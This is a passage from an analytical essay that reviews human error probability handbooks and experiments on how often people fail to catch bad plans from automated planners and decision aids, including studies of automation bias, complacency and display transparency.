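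The uncertainty bounds are also a matter of judgement. According to Bell and Swain, they represent roughly the 5th to the 95th percentile of the error probabilities expected across all scenarios, but they are not statistical confidence limits. An engineer who quotes "0.10, with bounds of 0.05 to 0.5" may lead a reviewer to think that these figures were measured. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the handbook's values are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that there is little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making. They say that analysts should use better data if they can find them.

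Better data now exist for some tasks. The NRC has gathered human error data from plant operations, simulators, experiments and other industries for a newer method, although its collection still includes expert judgement.

### How well the predictions hold up

Barry Kirwan and colleagues published the best-known test of these methods in 1997. Thirty working analysts estimated 30 human error probabilities whose true values only Kirwan's team knew. Ten analysts used each of three methods, including THERP and HEART. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38 per cent within a factor of three. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates correlated significantly with the true values.

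Kirwan and colleagues regarded this as support for the methods, and for some purposes it is, because the analysts could generally tell an error-prone task from a safe one. But a factor of ten in either direction is a large error for somebody who needs a miss rate. If the true rate is 5 per cent, estimates of 0.5 per cent and 50 per cent both count as accurate on this measure. In the running example, the lower estimate corresponds to one executed bad plan a year and the higher to a hundred.

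The International HRA Empirical Study later compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with emergencies in the Halden research reactor's simulator in Norway, while teams of analysts predicted which actions would go wrong and how often. The teams' estimates for the same action often differed by more than a factor of ten. In a follow-up study at an American plant, more than one team applied each method, so the researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Analysts using the same method still disagreed, largely because they had different ideas about what the crew would find difficult.

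These studies are better at revealing disagreement than at establishing the right answer. If the true probability of an error is 0.01, there is about a 13 per cent chance that at least one of 14 crews will make the error (1 − 0.99^14). A simulator study of that size cannot distinguish a miss rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, although a safety argument may depend on the difference. *Validating THERP* proposes a way to test the tabulated values themselves by experiment.

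### What happens when people check each other

There is little evidence that human checks work as well as organisations assume. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a paper for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, looked for evidence that the checking techniques common in the nuclear and energy industries are as reliable as companies expect, and found none. The consultancy Watson and Sides work for had reviewed safety-critical checks at a British nuclear site, where operating records linked a large proportion of human failures to checking. Two-person checks had become superficial and habitual. Some staff relied on the other person to spot mistakes, and some were reluctant to question a more senior colleague.

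Watson and Sides distinguish between work as intended, which appears in the safety documents, and work as performed. In one example, the documents require two operators to check that it is safe to move hazardous material. One pair decides to do the whole check twice, separately and at different times, which makes it more reliable than intended. In another pair, one operator does the check and the other watches. Both pairs would presumably sign the same form, so someone reading only the paperwork would give them the same credit.

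Hospitals have studied the question more closely because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) reports that a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checks led to fewer medication errors or less harm than single checks. The consultancy also distinguishes independent checks, in which two people verify the information separately, from primed checks, in which one tells the other something that could bias the result.

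In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues measured how often nurses do each kind of double check. They observed nurses at a children's hospital giving 5,140 doses of medicine, and compared what they saw with the patients' records to identify errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these, or 1 per cent, and a primed check for more than 92 per cent. Where policy required a double check, the researchers found no significant association between double-checking and errors.

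Thirty-six cases are too few to show whether independent checks work. The hospital believed it had thousands of independent checks but had almost none, so an analyst who relied on its written policy would have assessed a task that hardly anyone performed. Errors were less frequent when nurses chose to do an optional double check. This fits Swain and Guttmann's view that people are more alert during an unusual check than a routine one, although the nurses who asked for an extra check may simply have been more careful.

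A supervisor reviewing a plan can be primed too. If the screen shows the planner's success estimate beside the route, she learns what answer to expect before she checks the route.

### Do the values apply to a planner's work?

Swain and Guttmann's checkers were looking for colleagues' errors in tasks such as setting valves. Applying their figures to plan review assumes that an automated planner's errors are about as easy to find. Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Introduction* applies THERP values to a more distant task, estimating the errors that people make while developing software, but those are still human errors. To choose a value for an automated planner, the analyst has to decide which kind of colleague it resembles. A supervisor who treats a new planner as a novice may check it carefully, which would justify a miss rate of 0.05. After a thousand good plans, she may treat it as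 an expert, and 0.10 or 0.20 would be more appropriate, though it's possible that none of these values applies.

A more serious difficulty is the requirement that the checker should not have to interpret anything. Checking a route against restricted airspace on a map comes close to meeting it, but to recognise that a plan leaves too little battery to return against a rising headwind, the supervisor has to combine the forecast, the route and the drone's performance. Most of the reviewing that Ernst and colleagues expect of their fighter pilot is of this second kind. THERP's table has no value for it, so an analyst who uses the table anyway leaves out the hardest part of the task.

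Another method, from the American power industry's research institute EPRI, does deal with misleading information. Boring and Gertman (2016) reproduce its decision trees in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*. When an indicator does not read as the procedure leads the operator to expect, the error probability is 0.003 if the procedure warns of the difference, 0.01 if operators have practised that situation in a simulator, 0.1 if their general training should enable them to recognise the problem, and 1 if none of these applies. According to the accompanying notes, operators cannot be expected to work out from general knowledge how a particular instrument will behave when they have had no warning and are busy with other things.

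EPRI's trees concern instruments in a control room, so these values need as much caution as THERP's. Still, the situation resembles one in which a supervisor's screen shows a dangerous route in reassuring grey because the planner has no data on a threat. If she has no other source of information and no reason to doubt the colour, a miss rate of 1 is realistic for that kind of error, and an average of 0.10 would hide it.

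Defenders of the handbooks can accept most of these criticisms. SAFTENG's *Error Probabilities (Reason Model)*, a safety consultant's guide, describes assigning probabilities to errors as "still very much an art form", but argues that people agree about them enough to rank tasks sensibly. Kirwan's correlations support this. Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their values should be adequate for comparing arrangements within a plant and for "gross comparisons" between plants. An analysis also requires engineers to write down their assumptions about time, training and displays, so that others can challenge them. Boeing's engineers made an equally strong assumption about pilots without putting a number on it, which made it harder to question.

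This is a good defence of using the handbooks to compare designs. An engineer choosing between a supervisor who glances at a finished route and one who measures its clearances from an independent map can reasonably prefer the second, because the estimated miss rate is 0.01 rather than 0.10 and the reasons for the difference make sense. The defence does not support a claim that the second supervisor misses no more than one bad plan in 200, because the engineer would have to extrapolate below the lowest value in the table, for a task the table does not cover. The engineer could more defensibly start from 0.5, the upper bound for a routine check with a checklist. The operator would then expect to execute 100 bad plans a year, and would have good reason to test how often supervisors miss errors.

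## What experiments on reviewing automated plans have found

Researchers can show people deliberately bad plans and count how many accept them. These experiments resemble a supervisor's job more closely than the handbooks' studies of inspectors and valves, because the error comes from a computer and the person has to interpret what is on the screen. Miss rates are also higher. Where the published figures allow an estimate, people accepted roughly 16 to 40 per cent of the bad plans that software gave them, compared with Swain and Guttmann's value of 10 per cent for a routine check with a checklist.

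### Airline pilots and a gap between two storms

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment that tested 30 airline pilots on software for rerouting aircraft in flight. The pilots had flown commercial aircraft for an average of 9,300 hours. Each spent about three hours on the experiment, half of it in training, and decided how an aircraft should respond to bad weather in four cases.

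The researchers randomly assigned pilots to three versions of the software, ten to each. With the sketching version, pilots drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. The search version also let them ask for the shortest route that stayed within their chosen limits on turbulence and precipitation. The automatic version had both features and also suggested a route at the start of each case, before the pilot asked for one.

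In the third case, the computer suggested a bad route. An aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered across its path. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. A detour to the west was better because summer storms in Texas are changeable, and these two could have grown together. Oddly, a pilot who asked the computer for no turbulence and no precipitation got the eastern route, while one who would accept a little of each got the western route.

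| Version | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| Search on request | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The intervals, calculated here from the counts, are very wide because the groups were small. A difference between four pilots in ten and one in ten could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30). Layton and colleagues' conclusion that the design of a system can "induce" 40 per cent of pilots to choose a poor plan is too strong, because one of the sketching pilots arrived at the same route without any suggestion. If the sketching group is a fair guide, the automatic suggestion accounts for about 30 of the 40 percentage points.

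The pilots who accepted the bad route had not simply agreed with the computer. Nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those with the search version. Several plotted the western route but rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They had no other alternative in mind, so they went back to the computer's route without examining the storms around it as closely. One of them later said he would prefer the western route.

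These pilots completed only some of the five steps of a successful catch. They looked at the plan and the weather, but failed to understand how dangerous the gap was or to weigh it against the turbulence. In a log of mouse clicks, their work would have looked like a careful review, so an engineer can't infer a low miss rate from evidence that supervisors open the right displays and consider alternatives.

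The first case gives firmer evidence of how a suggestion changes what people examine. A line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, and all 30 pilots went north around it. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 chose that route, which turned south fairly close to the storm. Two of the 10 pilots who sketched their own routes chose the same one, and six stayed farther from the storm. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 experiments.

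Layton and colleagues attribute this to how the pilots worked. A pilot who sketched a route had to choose each leg in turn, so he zoomed in on the place where the route could turn south and saw how near that leg came to the storm. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a national map and decided it was fine. Nobody missed a bad plan in this case, because all the northern routes were reasonable. But someone who reviews a whole route at that scale is unlikely to notice that one leg has a small safety margin.

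The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not predicted this effect in the first case. They had looked at their own computer's route without considering what a change in the storm would mean. Designers who judge from their desks which plans will be hard to review may well make the same mistake.

Having supervisors draw every route themselves is not clearly better, because some sketching pilots chose inefficient routes. In the second case, where the computer's suggestion was sound, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south into headwinds. Their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three of them had never looked at the wind map. All ten pilots with the automatic version took the better northern route. In the third case, one sketching pilot avoided the bad gap by going east around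 the entire storm system, which used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith and colleagues (1997) drew on the results from both professions in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They conclude that seeing a computer's recommendation early in one's own evaluation of a problem can affect how one understands the situation, as well as which solution looks best. A poor recommendation can strongly push people towards a poor decision. A supervisor who approves plans nearly always sees the recommendation this early, because the automated planner has finished before she starts.

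### Wrong recommendations for missiles and targets

The airline pilots had to realise for themselves that a forecast might be wrong. Reviewers can also make mistakes when someone has given them the information the computer left out.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied this with a paper mock-up of a control screen for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, the operator had to choose a missile to send to it. The mock-up was a table showing the time left to decide on each possible pairing of missile and target. In the aided version, shaded circles beside the three best candidates showed the computer's ranking.

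Sixty-four engineering students took part after an hour and a half of training and a quiz. Six others failed the quiz and did not take part. Each participant did one trial with the circles and one without. In the aided trial, half the students also received intelligence that the computer's algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

The circles made the students significantly faster, but not significantly more accurate overall. Students gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (Cummings and Guerlain report p = 0.024). That figure is hard to interpret because they used McNemar's test, which compares two results from the same person, but each student saw either a right recommendation or a wrong one. The extra intelligence may also have made the problem harder, so some of the errors might have happened without any recommendation.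 A fairer comparison would give every student the same intelligence and show the wrong recommendation to only half.

The result led Cummings and Guerlain to remove the recommendations from their next prototype, although they do not claim that the test proves cause and effect. The computer would still work out which missiles could reach the target, because that means checking many fixed requirements, but the operator would choose among them unaided. This was a cautious decision about a weapon that nobody had yet operated, but it might slow operators down, since the students made decisions more slowly without the circles.

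Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, examined whether people cope better with wrong advice when the computer organises information than when it recommends a decision. Eighteen participants decided which friendly units should engage which enemy targets. In some conditions the computer presented the relevant information more conveniently, and in others it recommended what to do. The computer was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

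At 80 per cent reliability, the computer's errors reduced accuracy more when it had recommended a decision than when it had only organised the information. At 60 per cent, its errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of help. A plausible explanation is that participants learned to check a computer that was wrong two times in five, but relaxed when it was wrong once in five. If so, the result is worrying for the planner in the running example, which produces sound plans 98 per cent of the time, though the experiment did not test reliability near that level.

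Real pilots show a similar pattern. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which a computer advised pilots on handling ice on the aircraft. Pilots who had the advice did better than those without it when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommend that designers display the aircraft's state rather than instructions unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Designers of mission planners cannot fully follow this recommendation, because a planner's purpose is to produce a plan.

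### Showing the planner's reasoning

If the computer has to recommend a plan, the display can at least give the supervisor more information for judging it. Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much a display reveals about the automation's goals, reasoning and predictions. Many use the three-level Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. Suppose a planner recommends sending drone 2 to search a bay. At level 1, the display might add that the plan prioritizes speed over fuel economy. Level 2 adds the reasons for the choice, such as a headwind that would slow drone 1 more than drone 2. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome, such as arrival in twelve minutes, and the uncertainty of that prediction.

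Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested these additions in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants gave orders to a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a best and a second-best plan. Each participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander wanted.

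Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as transparency increased. They did not take longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload. Mercado and colleagues point out that in earlier research, similar benefits had come with slower responses and more work. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations at each transparency level, so one person's miss rate at a given level could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. The experiment can show a difference between displays across a whole group, but it is a poor way to measure an individual supervisor's reliability.

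A group of Australian researchers, including Bhaskara, Tatasciore, Gegoff and Loft, has since run a series of experiments on a similar task. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle for a mission as Plan A, and the participant accepts it or switches to Plan B. To check the advice, the participant has to compare the vehicles' capabilities, such as fuel consumption, weigh each by its importance to the mission, and allow for conditions that affect them. This is fairly close to real plan review, though choosing between two vehicles is much simpler than reviewing a route with hundreds of waypoints.

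The aid in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* was right 75 per cent of the time. Each participant used it with both low and high transparency, and half also saw the aid's confidence in its advice. Transparency made people more accurate in deciding when to follow the aid, but the confidence information did not. Ernst and colleagues' cockpit display gives the pilot a success percentage for each plan. A success percentage differs from confidence in a recommendation, but the finding on confidence information is a reason to doubt that a single percentage would help the pilot reject bad plans.

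"Accuracy" in these experiments covers both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Both matter because a display could make people catch more bad plans just by making them suspicious of every plan. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports that participants in at least one study improved on both when transparency increased. Their miss rate *M* and false rejection rate *F* in the override formula both fell, so they had become better at telling good plans from bad ones. The review also found some evidence that people responded faster, for example when starting evasive manoeuvres with drones.

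The improvement is moderate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which let participants choose how much of this information to see, puts the effect in the group's earlier experiments at 0.43, so moving from low to high transparency raised accuracy by a little under half a standard deviation. That is enough to justify a better display, but converting it into a miss rate would require knowing how accurate people were to begin with, how many of their errors involved good advice, and how many involved bad advice.

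Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the extra information around it. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to help most without one. People without a recommendation still seemed to study the information more closely. Participants were also faster and reported a lower workload with a high level of information than with a medium one, perhaps because the fuller display reduced the comparisons they had to make in their heads.

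Participants were also faster and more accurate overall with a recommendation than without one. This is consistent with the warnings from the missile and icing experiments, because overall accuracy can improve while the miss rate gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person working alone chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time. She then receives advice that is right 75 per cent of the time, accepts 95 per cent of the good advice and rejects half of the bad. Her overall accuracy rises to 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.50, or about 84 per cent, but on the missions where the advice is wrong, she now errs half the time instead of 30 per cent of the time. A safety argument based only on overall accuracy would leave out this increase in errors on the missions it is supposed to cover.

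More explanation does not always help. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles and changed its route when necessary, with advice from a software agent. In one experiment, participants had information about the current route only, and those who could see the agent's reasoning were less likely to accept its advice uncritically. When the researchers added a further detail that made the situation ambiguous, complacency returned and performance fell.

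In a second experiment, participants had information about both the current route and the suggested one. Access to the agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues think that a better-informed operator may be less vulnerable to confusing explanations. The two results suggest that reasoning is most useful when the supervisor has little other information to check a plan against, which is also when she is least able to tell whether the reasoning is correct.

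All of this evidence compares one display with another. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* left out the low-transparency condition because earlier studies had consistently found poor results with it. An engineer can use the experiments with some confidence to reject a screen that shows only a route and an accept button, but they provide much weaker support for any particular miss rate with a better screen.

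### Plans written by language models

A language model can describe a bad plan as fluently as a good one, which may make the supervisor's task harder. Ji and colleagues did not plant any flaws for their drone operators to find, so the operators' rough miss rate of 16 per cent comes from failed missions.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 participants worked with a language-model agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much participants took part in each stage. People and the agent worked well together when the plan was good and people stepped in during execution where necessary. But participants readily put too much trust in plans that only looked plausible.

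The tasks need no specialist knowledge, so the participants' misplaced trust is harder to attribute to inexperience. But a wrong flight booking in a simulation has no consequences for the participant, and a plan with a few steps in ordinary language is not much like a set of drone routes. The study is therefore better evidence that a plausible plan can mislead a reviewer than of how often one would mislead a trained supervisor.

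### Comparing the results

The experiments differ too much for an average miss rate to be very informative. The table gives a miss rate where one can be calculated from the counts, and otherwise the closest result.

| Study | People | Share of recommendations that were wrong | Miss rate or closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues, automatic suggestion | 10 airline pilots | 1 in 4 | 40% |
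| Layton and colleagues, search on request | 10 airline pilots | Depended on the limits the pilot set | 30% chose the poor route |
| Layton and colleagues, sketching only | 10 airline pilots | No recommendations | 10% chose the same poor route |
| Cummings and Guerlain | 64 students | 1 in 2 | More wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong |
| Rovira and colleagues | 18 participants | 1 in 5 or 2 in 5 | At 1 in 5, errors did more damage when the computer recommended a decision |
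| Mercado and colleagues | Volunteers in the role of vehicle operators | 3 in 8 | Better overall performance with more transparency |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Volunteers choosing vehicles | 1 in 4 | Better decisions about when to follow the aid with more transparency |
| Ji and colleagues | 10 drone operators | About 38%, estimated from failed missions | About 16%, a crude estimate |

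Part of the variation comes from how much evidence the reviewer had against the plan. The students in the missile experiment had heard a fact that contradicted the recommendation, and only had to apply it. The airline pilots could see the storms, but had to rely on their own experience to realize that the forecast might be wrong. Ji and colleagues' operators had to search the plan's summary, the model's reasoning and the code for any error. Because the tasks differ this much, an engineer can learn little about one of these situations from a figure measured in another.

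The available alternative also matters. In a choice between Plan A and Plan B, someone who guesses at random will reject half the bad recommendations, so a miss rate of 50 per cent shows no skill. The participant also knows that Plan B exists and can switch to it without penalty. A supervisor who rejects a real plan may have to delay the mission or ask for another plan that is no better. Several of the airline pilots were in a similar position after ruling out the western route, and they took the bad plan because it was the only one left.

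There are reasons to expect working supervisors to do better than these participants, many of whom were students with an hour or two of training. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* recruited 73 undergraduates, who received course credit and a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. Professionals know the vehicles and the terrain, and would be held responsible for an accident. They may also have colleagues to ask and more than a few minutes to decide.

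Experience may not make a large difference. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' choices and the amount or type of flying they had done. All the pilots were experienced, so the study could not show whether a novice would do worse, but thousands of hours in the air did not protect people from choosing the bad route. The pilots were also explaining their thoughts aloud to a researcher, which probably made them more careful than on an ordinary working day.

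Other features of laboratory experiments make people look more reliable than they would be at work, and the most important is probably how often the advice is wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* set the aid's reliability at 75 per cent, partly because that is high enough for people to rely on it and partly because it produces enough errors for statistical analysis. In a session of 150 missions, such an aid would be wrong about 37 times, while the planner in the running example, with 2 per cent bad plans, would be wrong three times. Participants who see an error every few minutes are constantly reminded to check, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

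Laboratory sessions are also short. The airline pilots judged four cases in about an hour and a half. They didn't see the software produce months of good routes before a bad one, and they didn't have to review plans at the end of a night shift.

Nobody can tell from these experiments whether the optimistic or the pessimistic errors are larger. An engineer who took the flight-planning experiment's 40 per cent at face value would expect 80 of the running example's 200 bad plans to go ahead each year. The confidence interval gives a range of about 24 to 148. The operator can accept only one a year. Even if the true figure were 24, working supervisors would have to miss bad plans at one twenty-fourth of the airline pilots' rate, while encountering errors far less often.

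## Automation complacency and automation bias

The airline pilots who tried the flight-planning software had about three hours' experience with it. A working supervisor may approve hundreds of sound plans before getting a bad one, and by then she has probably changed how she reviews them.

A hypothetical supervisor reviews survey routes for drones. In her first week, she compares each route with the chart of restricted airspace, the wind forecast and the battery figures. The planner is right every time, so she comes to trust it. Radio calls and other drones take up the time she used to spend on the forecast, and after a few months she opens the chart only when a route looks odd. One day the planner uses an old forecast and plans a route that would take a drone too far downwind to get home. The route looks normal, so she approves it without checking the forecast.

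She spent every minute she saved on necessary work, so she wasn't being lazy, and until that day none of her shortcuts had caused any harm. But the shortcuts also kept her from seeing evidence that could have corrected her. Once she stopped opening the forecast, she couldn't discover that the planner sometimes used an old one, so her trust kept growing whether or not the planner was reliable.

Her reduced checking is an example of automation complacency. Automation bias means giving automated advice too much weight relative to other evidence. The two overlap, because someone who never opens the forecast gives it no weight.

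### Steady automation and competing work

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Their participants flew a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the system missed. The share of malfunctions that the system handled stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels for others.

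After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability detected roughly a third of its failures, compared with roughly four in five for people using a system whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the system's reliability varied.

A supervisor's miss rate is hard to infer from the planner's average reliability, because complacency appeared when the automation behaved consistently and the operator had other work. Most organisations would like both conditions, and would not buy an erratic planner just because it might keep the supervisor alert.

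The participants still encountered failures fairly often. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the task more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People who also had other tasks were less likely to notice the failure than people who were only monitoring, and they were less likely to notice it late in the session than early. Each participant provided only one hit or miss.

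People sometimes keep watching after automation takes over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that studies of partly automated cars disagree on how drivers' attention and workload change. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. A supervisor's workload and her planner's track record therefore give an engineer reason to suspect complacency, but the engineer would need to observe her to know how much she checks.

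### Silent failures and wrong instructions

These monitoring experiments do not show whether people would have missed the same events without automation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested this directly. She published the experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999.

Skitka and her colleagues had eighty students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. The students had to press particular buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

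Eight short flights included 100 events in total. The aid stayed silent during six of them and gave a wrong instruction during another six. Missing an event because the aid is silent is an omission error, and following a wrong instruction is a commission error.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 41% missed | 3% missed |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 65% of instructions followed | No instructions to follow |
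| 88 ordinary events | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| All 100 events | 89% correct | 84% correct |

The aid made people more accurate overall but more than ten times as likely to miss events it failed to announce. The 3 per cent figure probably understates how often the unaided group missed events, because any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. But the same scoring applied to both groups, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

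The wrong instructions are the closer parallel to plan approval, because a bad plan is itself a wrong instruction. The silent events resemble cases where a plan validator raises no warning. Skitka's result suggests that supervisors with a validator would find fewer of the faults it does not flag than they would find unaided. If so, an engineer who measured the unaided detection rate and assumed it still held for those faults would overestimate the validator's benefit, even if the validator worked exactly as specified.

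Trust alone does not explain these errors well. The aid announced 94 per cent of the events and its instructions were right 94 per cent of the time, but the students who used it estimated both figures at about 82 per cent. Although they underestimated the aid, they still followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Students who gave higher estimates of how often its instructions were wrong made fewer errors of both kinds. Distrust may have made them check more, or those who checked more may have found more of the aid's mistakes. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors.

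The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and a gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds. Professional pilots also followed a false message in a simulated flight described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The crew alert system announced an engine fire, and virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them before the flight that they could check five other signs of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

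Their answers were correct, which is a problem for any safety argument that relies on interviews or written exams. A supervisor may know which data to check and be able to explain why, yet not check them when a plan arrives.

### Failing to look, and looking without rejecting

A miss rate does not show whether the supervisor failed to open the relevant data, such as a forecast, or opened it and approved the plan anyway. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task that distinguishes these failures. Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. To see the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, participants had to click on them, and the readings disappeared again after ten seconds, so the researchers could tell which ones a person had opened before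 accepting the diagnosis.

In two earlier experiments with a similar task, 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them made this commission error because they had not consulted all the necessary readings. Only a minority of the participants who had consulted them all made the error.

But some people did look. Manzey and colleagues concluded that a person can follow wrong advice in three ways. The invented supervisor, for example, may not open her wind forecast. She may open it, see the headwind and decide that the planner must have allowed for it. Or she may open it and close it without taking in what it shows. In a log of her clicks, the last two would look like diligent work, as the airline pilots' reviews would have.

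The distinction affects which remedy will help. Suppose the supervisor fully checks a share *c* of the bad plans she receives, misses a share *m*₁ of those, and misses a share *m*₀ of the ones she does not fully check. Her miss rate is

*M* = *c* × *m*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *m*₀.

Suppose a supervisor fully checks 60 per cent of bad plans, and misses 10 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest. Her overall miss rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 42 per cent. If training made her judgement perfect during full checks, the rate would fall only to 36 per cent. If she fully checked every plan with her present judgement, it would fall to 10 per cent. More checking might not have helped the airline pilots who explored other routes and still accepted the gap between two storms.

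Plans written by language models may make both failures more likely. In a 2025 experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, people readily trusted plans that only looked plausible. Some may have read the plan without checking anything, while others may have noticed something odd but let the fluent wording reassure them. Reading a model's explanation of its own plan can also feel like checking, but if the plan is wrong about the terrain, the explanation will probably contain the same error. An engineer estimating *c* should count only checks against data that did not come from the model.

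### Experience, training and instructions

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They found that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which also occurs in teams. In a later study of mammogram reading, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong computer recommendations made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

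The review's conclusion on training is slightly too strong. Skitka reports a second experiment in which 144 students worked with the same kind of fallible aid, either alone or in pairs. In their briefings, she told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must, and she taught the rest about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

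| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must verify, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 | 43% |

The explanation reduced commission errors significantly. Neither the order to verify nor the word on the screen had a significant effect by itself. None of Skitka's interventions reduced omission errors, which averaged 31 per cent. This makes sense if people need a specific instruction from the automation to prompt them to check. Even the best-briefed group followed more than two in five wrong instructions, so an engineer could reasonably add such a briefing but could not claim much credit for it in the safety argument.

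Working in pairs did not help either. If two people had each missed 31 per cent of the silent events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. The pairs may have done no better than people working alone partly because the second person also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, but a real co-pilot has other work too.

Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail affected people's reliance on it more than a run of good performance did. This is one reason to include automation failures in training. It also means that two equally skilled supervisors may check the same planner quite differently if one of them recently saw it make a mistake.

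### How much the planner does

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments gives some support for automating less to keep supervisors attentive. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved (average rank correlation 0.51), but people became worse at taking over by hand after a breakdown (−0.34). This decline was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, as every automated mission planner does.

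Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, have reservations about using experimental data to predict performance in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. The measure of performance after a breakdown also does not closely match plan review. It measures how well people do a job by hand once they know the automation has stopped, but a supervisor who receives a bad plan usually gets no signal that the automation has failed.

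In Manzey and colleagues' own study of 56 engineering students, the degree of automation made no difference to complacency or automation bias, a less encouraging result for designers who want to automate less. One aid only diagnosed the fault, a second also recommended repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the student confirmed them. Both problems appeared with all three aids, although Manzey and colleagues had expected more automation to make them worse.

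An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues even found an advantage in giving people a veto. One group's aid diagnosed faults and recommended actions. Another group's aid also carried out the actions unless the participant objected within a fixed time. The veto group spent more time cross-checking the diagnoses, perhaps because they had less to do by hand. Manzey and colleagues warn that the groups were under different time pressure and that practice affected the results. The finding also applies only if somebody is at the screen when the countdown starts.

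### Is complacency an explanation?

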